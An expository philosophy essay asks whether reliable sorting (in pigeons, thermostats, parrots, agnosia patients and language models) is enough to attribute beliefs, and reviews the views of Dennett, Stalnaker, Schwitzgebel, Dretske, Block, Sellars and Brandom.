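# Whether reliable categorisation is enough to justify attributing beliefs

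## What counts as sorting, as a concept and as a belief

To attribute a belief to a person, an animal or a machine is to say that it takes something to be true. Often the only reason for saying so is that it sorts things, responding one way to things of one kind and another way to the rest. Philosophers of mind and cognitive scientists disagree about how far sorting justifies attributing a belief, and they disagree about very different kinds of sorters.

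*Natural Concepts in Pigeons* (Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable, 1976) describes the classic case, in which pigeons learned to peck a key when a photograph contained a tree. They sorted new photographs almost as well as the ones from training. Agnosia is a stranger case. People with agnosia fail to recognise things through one sense, although their basic sensation, intellect and language are largely intact. Those with associative visual agnosia can describe an object, sketch it accurately and tell it apart from others, but cannot give its name or purpose by sight (Oliveira, Sousa and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing higher-order visual functions*). *Visual Agnosia for Line Drawings and Silhouettes* (Hiraoka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2009) describes a patient who had trouble only with line drawings and silhouettes, and who made precise copies of drawings she could not name. Language models, the programs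 behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can sort sentences by labelling each one true or false.

The patient may draw a key perfectly well and then sincerely say that they have no idea what it is. This case is a difficulty for the view that reliable sorting is always enough for belief, which implies that the pigeon believes there is a tree in the picture and that the model believes the sentences it labels true.

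### Sorting, and what can be added to it

A machine on a tomato farm sends each tomato down one of two chutes. If all the ripe ones go left this afternoon and all the unripe ones go right, the machine has sorted them. Categorisation in this minimal sense is giving the same response to different inputs of one kind and another response to inputs of another kind. Even a gate flapping at random would do this for about one in a thousand boxes of ten tomatoes.

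Reliability adds a claim about what would happen in cases that have not come up. The machine sorts reliably if it has a stable disposition to send ripe tomatoes left, so that it would do the same tomorrow or if the tomatoes came in a different order. Philosophers call such a disposition reliable differential response, and it is common. Photocells respond this way to light, and thermostats to temperature. Brandom's *Centrality of Sellars Two Ply Account of Observation* gives a simpler example, a chunk of iron. Iron rusts in some environments and not in others, and to that extent one can describe it as classifying its environments.

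A machine can sort a fixed set of items reliably without generalising, which requires being reliable on new instances of the kind. Suppose the machine holds a photograph of each of 200 tomatoes, with the right chute noted beside it. It would sort those 200 without error for years but have no response to the 201st. The pigeon result attracted attention because it showed generalisation, since a bird that had only memorised the training slides would have failed on new ones.

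Context-sensitive sorting goes a step further, giving the same input different responses depending on the setting or the task. A machine might have to send half-ripe tomatoes left on export days, because they will ripen on the ship, and right on market days. This does not make the machine much more like a mind, since even a thermostat with a night setting can do it. The thermostat switches the heating on at 17 degrees during the day and leaves it off at 17 degrees after midnight. Many of the photographs counted as positive in one pigeon experiment and negative in another, but each bird worked in only one experiment, so Herrnstein and colleagues did not test whether a single bird could switch.

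A concept is a capacity to think of things as being of a kind, such as thinking of tomatoes as ripe or of a shape in a photograph as a tree. People disagree about what this takes beyond sorting, and some of the disagreement is easy to miss because they use the word "concept" in different senses. Herrnstein and colleagues measured sorting that generalised, and wrote that their pigeons had demonstrated a concept. A philosopher who expects a concept to play a role in reasoning too, so that thinking of something as a tree leads to other thoughts about it, can accept all their measurements and still doubt that the pigeons have the concept of a tree.

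### Believing, and some things that resemble it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes belief as the attitude we have, roughly, whenever we take something to be the case. This philosophical sense is broader than the everyday English one, which suggests faith or hesitation. One of the entry's examples is the belief that we have heads, which a person can hold without thinking about their head at the time.

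A belief has two parts: a content, such as that this crate of tomatoes is ripe, and the attitude of taking that content to be true. The two can vary separately. One grower may hope that the crate is ripe, while another doubts it and a third believes it. Attributing a belief on the strength of sorting is therefore correct only if the sorter has a state with the content in question and takes that content to be true.

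Most accounts distinguish taking something to be true from hoping or imagining it by the role that the state plays. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) describes three parts of that role. Evidence typically causes the belief, the belief leads people to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if its content were true, and people treat that content as settled when they reason. A grower who believes that the crate is ripe may sell it today, eat from it if hungry, or conclude that the next row needs another week. Such a state is decoupled, meaning that it can serve many actions, depending on what else the grower believes and wants. A coupled state triggers one fixed response, like the ripeness signal in the sorting machine, which only ever opens a chute.

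Perceiving is closely related to believing and usually causes it. Someone who looks at a red shirt in good light will normally come to believe that the shirt is red. But a person can perceive something one way and believe otherwise. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to a person who has measured them and firmly believes that they are equal. A system could likewise register a difference between two kinds of input without believing anything about either.

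A guess also has a content. Someone who calls heads says that the coin will land heads, but they do not take this to be true and would be foolish to plan around it. People can also act on a content without believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes belief from acceptance, the attitude of a scientist who treats a theory as settled for the purposes of their research while doubting that it is literally true.

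Finally, a skill may involve no content at all. Gilbert Ryle, a British philosopher, distinguished knowing how, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle, from knowing that, such as knowing that Seoul is the capital of Korea. A cyclist steers into each wobble, apparently without holding a belief about the angle of the wheel. Some philosophers think that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, so the distinction is contested. If it holds, perhaps the pigeon knows how to get grain out of tree pictures without taking anything to be true of them.

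### Two claims about sorting and belief

The *constitutive claim* is that reliable sorting is itself belief. On this view, if a system has a stable disposition to give one response to things of kind K and other responses to the rest, then it believes that a thing is K when it gives that thing the K-response. The weaker *evidential claim* is that sorting reliably and believing are different, but reliable sorting is still enough evidence to attribute the belief.

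The evidential claim can be true even if the constitutive claim is false. The rings in a tree trunk are not the tree's age, but counting them is a good way to find out the age, at least where there is one growing season a year. The count is much less informative in parts of the tropics, where many trees do not form regular annual rings. Evidence in general depends on a background connection, which may hold in one population but not in another. Among adult humans, a person who reliably separates edible mushrooms from poisonous ones nearly always has beliefs about which are which. We have to find out whether the same is true of a bird or a machine that sorts them as reliably. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, proposes testing AI with methods that scientists devised for animals, infants and brain-injured patients. It also suggests that current models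 succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system, which is a reason for care in assuming that the connection found in humans holds for them.

The constitutive claim is about what believing is, so it has to hold for every sorter, and one clear case of reliable sorting without belief refutes it. Most people would offer the thermostat as a counterexample. A defender can reply that thermostats have very simple beliefs, or can say instead that belief requires a richer pattern of responses than sorting, which is a different claim.

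Even if the constitutive claim were true, a good test score would not settle the matter, because a score is a finite run of responses and the claim concerns a disposition. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out more generally that task performance is at best defeasible evidence of competence, meaning evidence that later findings can overturn. A model may do well on a test because the items were in its training data, as with the farm machine and its 200 photographs.

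A little probability theory helps to keep "some evidence" apart from "enough evidence". Write B for the hypothesis that a system has the belief and S for the finding that it sorts reliably. By Bayes' theorem,

P(B | S) = P(S | B) P(B) / [P(S | B) P(B) + P(S | not B) P(not B)].

Reliable sorting (S) is some evidence of belief (B) whenever believers are more likely to sort reliably than non-believers, so that P(S | B) is greater than P(S | not B). The strength of the evidence depends on how much greater it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the initial probability of B is 0.5 and that 90 per cent of believers sort reliably. If only 10 per cent of non-believers do so, observing S raises the probability of B to 0.9. If 80 per cent of non-believers do so, because sorting is easy to achieve by other means, the probability rises only to about 0.53. On the constitutive claim, nothing without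 the belief can sort reliably, so P(S | not B) is zero and S proves B.

This is why the word "alone" matters in the question of whether sorting alone justifies attributing a belief. Hardly anyone denies that sorting is some evidence. Brandom thinks differential response is nowhere near sufficient for empirical knowledge, but he calls it obviously necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts acting as though something is the case as, at first sight, fairly good evidence of believing it, though acting in this sense includes much more behaviour than pecking a key. People disagree about what must be added to sorting, if anything: what else the system does with the information, what goes on inside it, or its self-reports, meaning what it says about its own states, confidence or reasons.

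*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces this dispute in AI back to Alan Turing, who proposed a behavioural test for whether machines can think, and the philosopher John Searle, who held that no amount of behavioural success could settle the question. Researchers can make progress on the evidence without choosing between them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's various outputs can be predicted from a single underlying belief state, and explicitly leaves open what would justify using the word "belief". *Belief and representation in nonhuman animals* raises the same issue for animals, asking whether visible similarities between human and animal behaviour justify concluding that the same kind of psychological state underlies both.

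### Three families of theory

What must be added to sorting for it to amount to belief depends on what a belief is, and most philosophers' answers fall into three families. According to representationalism, believing something means having an internal state that has that content and plays the right role, so that it is available for inference and planning. In Jerry Fodor's version, these states are sentences in an inner language of thought. Other representationalists compare them to maps.

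According to dispositionalism, to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and perhaps feel in ways that fit it. For example, a believer tends to rely on the belief when making plans and to be surprised if it turns out false. Internal structure matters only insofar as it produces these dispositions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls a version of the view wide if it includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, and narrow if it excludes them.

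Interpretationism, the view of Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, holds that a system believes whatever an observer must attribute to it in order to predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent. Dennett accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated chess computer could have beliefs in this sense.

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief*, calls dispositionalists and interpretationists superficialists, because both think that actual and potential behaviour and conscious experience fix all the facts about belief, whatever the underlying machinery. None of the three families has to treat belief as a great achievement. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that people who attribute beliefs to animals or language models need not credit them with minds like ours, or with consciousness.

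### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is an artificial neural network, which consists of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. It operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for each possible next token, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). The program picks a likely token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete. To compute the probabilities, the network turns every token into a list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer, based on other tokens in the sequence. These numbers are the model's internal activations, and researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read properties off them, such as whether a sentence is true. The weights come from training in two stages. In pretraining, an algorithm repeatedly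 adjusts them so that the network better predicts the next token in an enormous body of text. In posttraining, developers train the network further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its responses, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing text. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring from pretraining that such a system only predicts tokens, an error they call the redescription fallacy. When a user asks whether Trenton is the capital of New Jersey, the model might give "true" a probability of 0.97 and "false" 0.02, and the program will almost certainly print "true". Many programs draw the token at random according to these probabilities, so when the two numbers are closer together, the same question can get different answers on different occasions.

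## The case that a rich enough pattern of responses is belief

Most people offer the thermostat as a counterexample to the claim that a rich enough pattern of responses is belief, but Daniel Dennett was willing to say that it has beliefs. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) wrote that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough. He similarly described clams as keeping their shells shut for as long as they believe there is danger about. He called his own position perverse, but defended it because he thought it a mistake to look for some further fact that makes a few of these attributions real and the rest pretence.

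### What a thermostat could believe

Dennett starts from a method of prediction he calls the intentional strategy. To predict what something will do, the predictor treats it as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it has come across, and what it ought to want. The predictor then expects it to do whatever would get it what it wants if those beliefs were true. People use this method on each other all the time. In one of Dennett's examples, a woman on the telephone repeats that the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and asks for a bottle of wine. Anyone who overhears can predict that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying wine.

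Dennett argues that a Martian who predicted people's behaviour by physics alone, through a gigantic calculation from the position of every particle, would miss something real. Talk of belief is therefore more than a substitute for physics that observers don't know. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with many different finger movements and sounds, and the effect on the market will be about the same. A list of particle positions does not show what these orders have in common. Observers can choose whether to use the intentional strategy, but whether it works on a given system is an objective matter. Dennett holds that having beliefs is nothing more than being a system on which the strategy works reliably.

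This view seems to let us attribute beliefs to anything. A lectern could count as a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because attributing these beliefs to it gives us no predictive power. We already knew that it would do nothing, and chose the beliefs to fit.

On this view a thermostat still counts as a believer, though it believes very little. Dennett points out that we would be too generous to say that it believes the room is too cold and the boiler is off, because the same control unit, connected to different sensors and motors, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Nothing about the unit itself makes its state about heat. At most, it believes that something is too far one way or the other.

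Suppose engineers give the thermostat other ways to find out about the temperature. It can see people shivering, understand them when they say they are cold, and infer that it is probably somewhere cold from learning that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also buys fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition lets its states serve as conclusions and premises in more inferences, and makes it harder to move the device to a water tank without it going wrong or noticing the change. Eventually heat is the only subject that fits its states, and Dennett says the device then has beliefs about heat. He finds "no magic moment" in the transition from the simple thermostat to a system that really represents its surroundings.

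Dennett agrees that only a complicated interior could produce such behaviour. But he thinks an internal feature counts as a representation only because it helps regulate the behaviour of a system on which the intentional strategy works, so facts about the interior cannot show that a system with the right pattern of behaviour lacks beliefs. He even expects some version of Fodor's language of thought to prove correct for human brains. That would explain how people come to have the pattern, but on his view they would still have beliefs if it turned out false.

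Dennett counts even one reliable response as belief, though only in the most degenerate case, and holds that everything above it differs in degree. *True Believers* does require a believer's behaviour to be "reliably and voluminously predictable", and a thermostat's two-position switch gives an observer little to predict. *AI Wellbeing* attributes a stricter test to Dennett, in which attributing beliefs to a system must explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. A thermostat probably fails that test, since anyone who knows how it works can predict the switch without mentioning beliefs. In *True Believers*, however, Dennett resists making a thing's status depend on how much engineering the observer knows.

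The lack of a sharp boundary between things with beliefs and things without them does not show that a thermostat has beliefs. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, accepts most of Dennett's picture but points out that even when a property comes in degrees, some things can lack it entirely. He proposes a *unity condition*, on which we may attribute beliefs and desires only if doing so unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. He imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical. One stimulus and one movement account for all the facts, so talk of what the creature thinks adds nothing. An animal that gets food in many ways, prompted by many sights and smells, can meet this condition. Its situations share only the fact that in each of them it could do something to get food, or that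 each closely resembles situations in which it could, which allows for mistakes. Bennett's condition excludes the thermostat but keeps the most persuasive part of Dennett's case, the real pattern that the Martian misses.

### What a single response leaves open

Robert Stalnaker, an American philosopher, defined belief in a way that lets us say exactly what the thermostat lacks. According to Stanley's *"Assertion" and Intentionality*, Stalnaker defines believing that P as being disposed to do whatever would tend to satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true. He defines desiring that P as being disposed to do whatever would tend to make P true if one's beliefs were true. Each definition mentions the other state, so neither a belief nor a desire has a typical behaviour of its own, and we can predict an action only from the two together.

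A thermostat that closes its switch at 17 degrees behaves as it would if it wanted a warm room and believed that the room was cold and that closing the switch would heat it. It behaves equally as it would if it wanted an icy room and believed that the boiler blows out cold air. Someone who prefers the first interpretation is relying on what the thermostat is for, which is a fact about the people who bought it. More of the same behaviour will not show which interpretation is right, because both predict every closing of the switch.

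An animal with several desires is easier to interpret. Suppose a hungry fox walks into a barn on a wet night. It may believe that there are hens inside or that the barn is dry, or it may have no relevant belief, only a habit of walking into the barn. Each hypothesis would explain what the fox does that night, but they lead to different predictions about other nights.

| Situation | Believes there are hens inside | Believes the barn is dry | Has only the habit |
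|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, wet night, door open | Goes in | Goes in | Goes in |
| Hungry, dry night, door open | Goes in | Stays out | Goes in |
| Well fed, wet night, door open | Stays out | Goes in | Goes in |
| Hungry, dry night, door shut | Digs under the wall | Stays out | Stops at the door |

If the fox behaves as in the second column throughout, one belief explains its behaviour on four different evenings. Changing what the fox wants while its information stays the same distinguishes the hypotheses. A sceptic could still defend the other hypotheses by inventing odd desires, but would need a new one for almost every row. Nobody can run this test on the thermostat, because there is only one desire to attribute to it.

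Even the full table does not settle what the fox believes, since the fox would behave in the same way if it believed that there were ducks in the barn. Stalnaker therefore adds a condition on what causes the state. A creature that believes that P is in a state that, under optimal conditions, it would be in only if P, and would be in because of P or something that entails P. In Stanley's account of the theory, the state's connection with action makes it a belief instead of some other kind of representation, and its causal connection with the world gives it a determinate content.

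Stalnaker's definition is not very demanding. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that under this definition a simple reinforcement learning agent (a program that adjusts its behaviour to gain more reward) would have beliefs if it responded to changes in its environment in ways that promoted its goals. The definition also has an awkward consequence when applied to everything an agent believes at once. As Pettit (1998) explains in *Practical Belief and Philosophical Theory*, the agent's total belief state is then the set of possible worlds in which its behaviour would best satisfy its desires, and it believes P if P is true in all of them. A necessary truth is true in every possible world, so a fox that believes anything believes every theorem of arithmetic, along with everything that its other beliefs entail. Stalnaker has replies, but they do not convince Stanley. Pettit takes the consequence as a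 reason to distinguish further kinds of believing, such as one that also involves a disposition to judge that P, but he still holds that every belief requires a disposition to act as if P.

### Schwitzgebel's superficialism

For Schwitzgebel, the pattern includes conscious experience and movement from one mental state to another as well as outward behaviour. In his example, someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous is disposed to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted at the sight of them, and to think less of a friend's taste on seeing the friend in a pair. These dispositions hold only other things being equal. The same person might keep quiet to spare a friend's feelings, or wear a pair to drive away an unwanted suitor, in which case wearing them belongs to the pattern as much as refusing does. On his account, to believe that they are hideous is to have enough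 of this pattern across a wide range of situations, whatever machinery produces it.

Part of his defence appeals to intuition. Suppose an alien sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees, recoils, and goes on to act, think and feel about them as a human who hates them would. Most of us would say the alien believes they are hideous, even if its insides were as unlike ours as possible. We would deny that belief to a creature with insides very like ours but none of these dispositions.

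He also asks what we want the word "belief" for. Suppose people reserved it for creatures with our internal architecture and called the alien's state "schmelief". They would soon need a third word for what the two states have in common, because that is what matters when they choose a birthday present or guess what someone thinks of a new boyfriend. They would use the third word for most of the purposes that "belief" serves now.

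Some philosophers reply that a scientific account of belief has to describe the underlying cognitive machinery. Schwitzgebel doesn't object to studying that machinery, but thinks the result would be a theory of belief in humans, or perhaps in mammals. He compares belief with extraversion. It would be interesting to find the brain mechanism behind extraversion, but a person with the whole pattern and a different mechanism would still be an extravert. Curry (2018), in *How Beliefs Are Like Colors*, similarly distinguishes the beliefs that people attribute to each other and to cats from the cognitive states that some scientists posit. For Curry, to believe is to live in a pattern that someone who attributes beliefs identifies with taking the world to be a certain way.

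The comparison with extraversion is persuasive up to a point. But nobody thinks extraversion has content, so the comparison doesn't help us decide whether the fox's state is about hens or ducks.

Schwitzgebel includes conscious experience in the pattern of responses that makes up a belief. If a creature avoided plaid dungarees but felt secret delight whenever it saw them, we would hesitate to say that it found them hideous. A being with all the outward behaviour but no experience would be at best an in-between case, because it would have one important part of the pattern and lack another. Schwitzgebel thinks that agreement on whether machines are conscious may be a long way off, and that people will need a way to talk about them until then. He therefore introduces *belief\**, which requires the behavioural dispositions, and the cognitive ones that can be described in terms of behaviour, but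 no experience.

A robot in a nursing home shows how belief\* would work. Someone moves the pills while the robot is out of the room. At pill time, it goes to the old drawer, finds nothing, asks whether anybody has moved them, and starts searching instead of continuing to the patient without them. It believed\* that the pills were in the drawer. For a model that only produces text to believe\* a proposition, Schwitzgebel requires it to affirm the proposition when asked, rely on it where relevant, rarely deny it, draw its obvious consequences, and keep to it until new evidence arrives. In March 2025, he judged that the models then available met these requirements for common knowledge, such as the capital of France, but not in general.

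A single reliable response therefore falls well short of belief and even of belief\*. A robot that rolled to the same drawer every evening and did nothing else about pills would have only one of the responses that make up the pattern. Schwitzgebel does not say how many responses are enough and thinks that no exact number exists, as with personality traits. His view allows that machines and animals could have beliefs, but it does not support the claim that sorting alone is enough for belief.

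### Dretske's gauges

Fred Dretske approached belief from the other side, through the causes of a state instead of its effects. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines what it is for a signal to carry information. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k stands for what the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given the reading, the probability of petrol is 1. The connection must also be lawful. If two telephones happen to ring at the same moments by coincidence, neither carries information about calls to the other.

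Dretske demands a probability of 1 because he wants information to survive copying, so that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. Suppose that 0.9 were enough and that each of two links had a reliability of 0.91. If the errors were independent, the chain would have a reliability of about 0.83, so it would fail to carry the information even though each link did. Dretske also gives the example of a ball drawn from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones. The ball is very likely to be red, but nobody knows that it is red just from knowing what was in the bag.

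On this definition there is no false information. If the tank is empty, nothing carries the information that it has petrol in it. Beliefs can be false, so a belief cannot simply be a state that currently carries information. Dretske solves this by distinguishing a type of internal state from its instances. While a creature is learning, a type of state acquires the function of carrying the information that something is F. Later instances keep that content whether or not they carry the information. A false belief is an instance that fails to carry it, like a stuck gauge that still reads "half full" when the tank is empty. Pettit's summary of the account adds that training recruits the state to produce the behaviour that is appropriate when something is F.

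Dretske's answer on single responses is nearly the opposite of Schwitzgebel's. On his account, an ordinary thermostat carries information and uses it to control a boiler, but it has no beliefs because it has learned nothing. A trained animal with one response to trees might have a belief. Robert Brandom's parrot, which squawks "red" at red things, also seems to qualify if training gave an inner state the right function. For sorters that learn, this account comes closest of the four to the constitutive claim, though how close depends on whether learning can give a state one function rather than another.

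### Trees, or leafy textures

Suppose a bird learns to peck at pictures of trees, and an inner state, T, produces each peck. In training, the bird saw 40 slides with trees and 40 without. Every tree slide had a leafy texture, and no other slide did. T occurred at all 40 tree slides and none of the others.

After training, the bird gets 100 new slides: 40 with trees, 10 with leafy wallpaper but no trees, and 50 with neither. It pecks at the trees and the wallpaper. The bird has made ten mistakes if T means "tree", but none if T means "tree or leafy texture". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because an interpreter can take any apparent mistake and add "or" and whatever caused it to the content of the state. If that is always allowed, the bird can never be wrong, which makes it hard to recognise the state as a belief.

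Dretske's appeal to the learning period would help if T had carried the information "tree" during that period. On the training slides, the probability of a tree given T was 1, but so was the probability of a tree or a leafy texture. If an experimenter had slipped in a wallpaper slide on the second day, the bird would have pecked at it. Dretske's own requirement of a lawful connection strengthens the objection. He says that if all the spheres in some place merely happen to be plastic, a state can carry the information that a thing is a sphere without carrying the information that it is plastic. By the same reasoning, if all the leafy things in the training set merely happened to be trees, T may have carried information about leafiness and never about trees.

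Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, start from a weaker link than Dretske's. If a belief has the content P when it is positively correlated with P, it can be wrong. In the new set of slides, the probability of a tree is 0.4 and rises to 0.8 given T, so T could mean "tree" and be wrong one time in five. But T also raises the probability of "tree or leafy texture", from 0.5 to 1. Correlation permits both contents, so something else has to determine which one T has. Sober and colleagues identify circumstances in which natural selection would lead organisms to form a belief with the narrower content. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, is less hopeful about combining correlation with function and argues that Dretske's attempt to do so fails, though in a way that points towards a better theory.

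Stalnaker's appeal to optimal conditions is another possible solution to the disjunction problem. If the bird had a perfect view and plenty of time, perhaps only a tree would put it into T, and the wallpaper pecks would then be errors made in poor conditions. Speaks (2003), in *Three Views of Language & the Mind*, reports wide agreement that this solves the disjunction problem, but shows that it creates another. When conditions are optimal, a tree is only part of the reason why the bird is in T. The bird's eyes are also working and nothing is deceiving it. So T indicates "there is a tree and conditions are optimal", which implies that anyone who believes anything also believes that their own conditions are optimal. Stalnaker's defenders could exclude such background facts from the content of beliefs. But people do sometimes believe that their eyes are working properly, and the theory could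 not then explain how.

A richer pattern of responses also helps here. Suppose that T also guides the bird when it wants to roost, build a nest or escape a cat. Those actions succeed if there is a tree and fail if there is only wallpaper, so "tree" explains their success in a way that "tree or leafy texture" does not. Stalnaker's definition then favors "tree" without relying on optimal conditions. If T only ever produces pecks for grain, it is a coupled state, and nothing in the bird's behaviour makes one answer better than the other. The experimenter's intention to show trees doesn't decide between them, because it is a fact about the experimenter and not the bird, just as the owner's reason for buying a thermostat is a fact about the owner.

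### Block's machine

If a rich enough pattern of responses is all there is to believing, it should not matter how a system produces the pattern. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine meant to show that it does matter. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When somebody types a remark, the machine looks up a stored conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. After the person replies, it looks up a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine can talk as sensibly as a person for an hour, but all it does is look up each line in a list. Block was writing about intelligence, and he thought the machine had none of its own. The example extends easily to belief, since the machine can state that Paris is the capital of France, and defend the claim, without doing anything that looks like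 thinking about Paris.

One answer is to accept the result. Schwitzgebel notes that on a purely behavioural view even an entity of solid balsa wood would have beliefs, if it always acted and reacted as a believer does. Such an entity is presumably impossible, but a view about what belief is has to cover it. His own view gives an answer that is easier to accept, because a machine without experiences could be an in-between case at best. Belief\* doesn't allow that answer, and could avoid the result only on the grounds that Block's machine cannot reply after the hour is up and cannot fetch the pills.

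Pettit mentions an amendment, from Block and Frank Jackson, that requires the dispositions to be organised in a certain way. This rules out the machine as a believer, but it gives up the idea that only the pattern matters. Dretske can rule it out too, because none of its internal states acquired its function through learning. That commits him to saying that two machines with the same insides and behaviour could differ in what they believe because of their pasts. Schwitzgebel denies this, because on his account a believer's causal history matters only if the dispositions themselves depend on it.

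Dennett's remarks on complexity suggest a reply that does not change the definition of belief. He points out that when designers increase what a system can take in or do by ten per cent, its internal complexity tends to grow by orders of magnitude. Suppose that a conversation has 20 turns and that there are 1,000 sensible things to type at each. The list then needs 10⁶⁰ branches, and the Earth has only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Anything that really does talk sensibly for an hour must therefore use compact principles that it can apply to new cases, not a list. This supports the evidential claim, because a rich pattern in a real system is good evidence of organisation inside it, but it does not support the claim that the pattern is belief, which even an imaginary counterexample can refute. The argument also depends on the size of the list, which can be short for a sorting task, as with the farm machine,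 which needs only 200 entries for its 200 photographs.

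## The case that responding reliably is not yet applying a concept

On Dretske's account, a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" at red things might believe that they are red. The American philosopher Robert Brandom uses the parrot to argue the opposite. He thinks the squawk, however reliable, means nothing to the bird because the bird can do nothing further with it. By contrast, a driver who says that a traffic light is red will also deny that it is green, stop the car, and answer a passenger who disagrees.

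### Sellars's two-part account of observation

The argument goes back to Wilfrid Sellars's *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). Sellars considered the suggestion that a person has the concept of green if they respond to green things, in good light, by saying "This is green". He replied that the person must also know which conditions are good for telling colours by looking. Knowing this takes further concepts, so a person can have the concept of green only as part of "a whole battery of concepts".

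As Brandom reconstructs the account, an observation combines a reliable differential response, such as a tendency to say "green" when something green is in view, with a commitment. Someone who calls a tie green has to accept that it is coloured, gives up the right to call it blue all over, and must give a reason if challenged. Sellars called this practice the game of giving and asking for reasons. To grasp the concept of green is to be able to take part in this practice, which means being able to tell what follows from calling something green, what would be evidence for it and what would rule it out.

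Sellars separates the two components with a story about John, who works in a tie shop. When the shop installs electric lighting, John starts calling ties green that turn out to be blue in daylight. After a few such mistakes, he still feels inclined to say "green" under the lamps, but he says "It looks green" instead. He responds to the tie as before but no longer commits himself to its being green. A parrot that went quiet under the lamps would not be doing the same thing, because it has no commitment to withhold.

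Sellars adds that for John's report to express knowledge, John must also know that his reports are reliable signs of green things. This seems to lead to a regress, since John could learn that only from earlier observations, which would have required the same knowledge. Sellars answers that John needs this knowledge only when he makes the present report. He can now cite past cases he remembers as evidence, even if he did not count as knowing anything when they happened. People believe many things without knowing them, so the argument about belief doesn't depend on this extra condition.

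### The parrot, the photocell and the argument

Brandom (2008), in *How Analytic Philosophy Has Failed Cognitive Science*, imagines a parrot that squawks "That's red" in exactly the circumstances in which a human observer would say it. A photocell tuned to the right wavelengths could do the same. Someone with their back to the road could learn from any of the three that the traffic light is red, but Brandom points out that they would learn it in different ways. With the parrot or the photocell, they would rely on a correlation between the signal and red things, as they would with a thermometer. The human observer gives testimony, and the listener can use the observer's claim itself, that the light is red, as a premise in reasoning.

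We can set out the argument as follows:

1. A parrot can respond to red things as reliably as a human observer.
2. The observer understands "That's red" and the parrot does not.
3. So understanding it takes more than responding reliably.
4. What the observer has in addition is a grasp of the response's role in reasoning, as a reason for some claims and against others.
5. Believing that something is red requires a content that the believer grasps in this way.
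6. So responding reliably to red things is not yet believing that they are red.

Anyone who thinks belief requires understanding can go straight from step 3 to the conclusion, without agreeing that what is missing is a role in reasoning. This matters because Brandom's best-known critics reject his account of what is missing but do not want to argue that the parrot applies a concept.

### What follows from "red"

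An observer who calls a tomato red is ready to call it coloured and to deny that it is green all over. The observer will also accept "It's scarlet" as enough to show that something is red. The parrot does none of this, but a trainer might teach it to. Suppose the bird learns eleven colour words, and learns to squawk "coloured" on hearing any of them and "no" on hearing that something is two of them all over. The 11 responses of the first kind and 55 of the second cover most of the inferences that Brandom mentions when he discusses red. Even so, few people would be much more inclined to say that the bird knew what red was.

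One of Brandom's other examples suggests what is still missing. If the thing in my hand is a raspberry, and it is red, then it is ripe. Neither fact is enough alone, since a red fire engine isn't ripe and nor is a green raspberry. Most everyday inferences are like this, and people can usually see what follows from a combination of facts that they have never met before. A creature with 100 ways of classifying things has 4,950 pairs of them to deal with and 161,700 triples, so a trainer could not get far by teaching the answers one at a time. A few inferences would therefore not do if each were a separate trick. A creature that could combine even a modest number of classifications in new ways would be much more like the observer. (Language models, which combine sentences all day long, are a harder case than the parrot.)

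A response's role in reasoning also helps to determine what it is about. Brandom describes a physicist who can tell at a glance that a mu meson, a subatomic particle, has passed through a cloud chamber, where it leaves a visible hooked trail. The physicist's response is linked just as reliably to the trail, and to the trail's image on the retina, as to the particle. Brandom counts it as a report of a mu meson because of what the physicist takes to follow from it, for instance that the thing is much smaller than a finger, which nobody would conclude about the trail.

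### Whether the parrot is as reliable, and what it lacks

Brandom stipulates that the parrot is as reliable as the observer, but he doubts that one could stipulate this for every concept, because what people know affects how they respond. He thinks, though he isn't sure, that he has become so familiar with the Müller-Lyer illusion that neither line looks longer to him any more. He also finds it hard to imagine a creature that could reliably pick out cruel or courageous acts with no grasp of the relevant concepts. If he is right, sorting acts by cruelty is much better evidence of having a concept than sorting things by colour. But a parrot that sorts red things in daylight would still be a counterexample to the constitutive claim.

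To show that reliability can come without understanding, Brandom imagines a wand whose handle lights up whenever it points at something "grivey". Its owner discovers that cats and doorknobs are grivey but dogs and window shades are not. The owner can apply the word without mistakes and without knowing what it means for something to be grivey.

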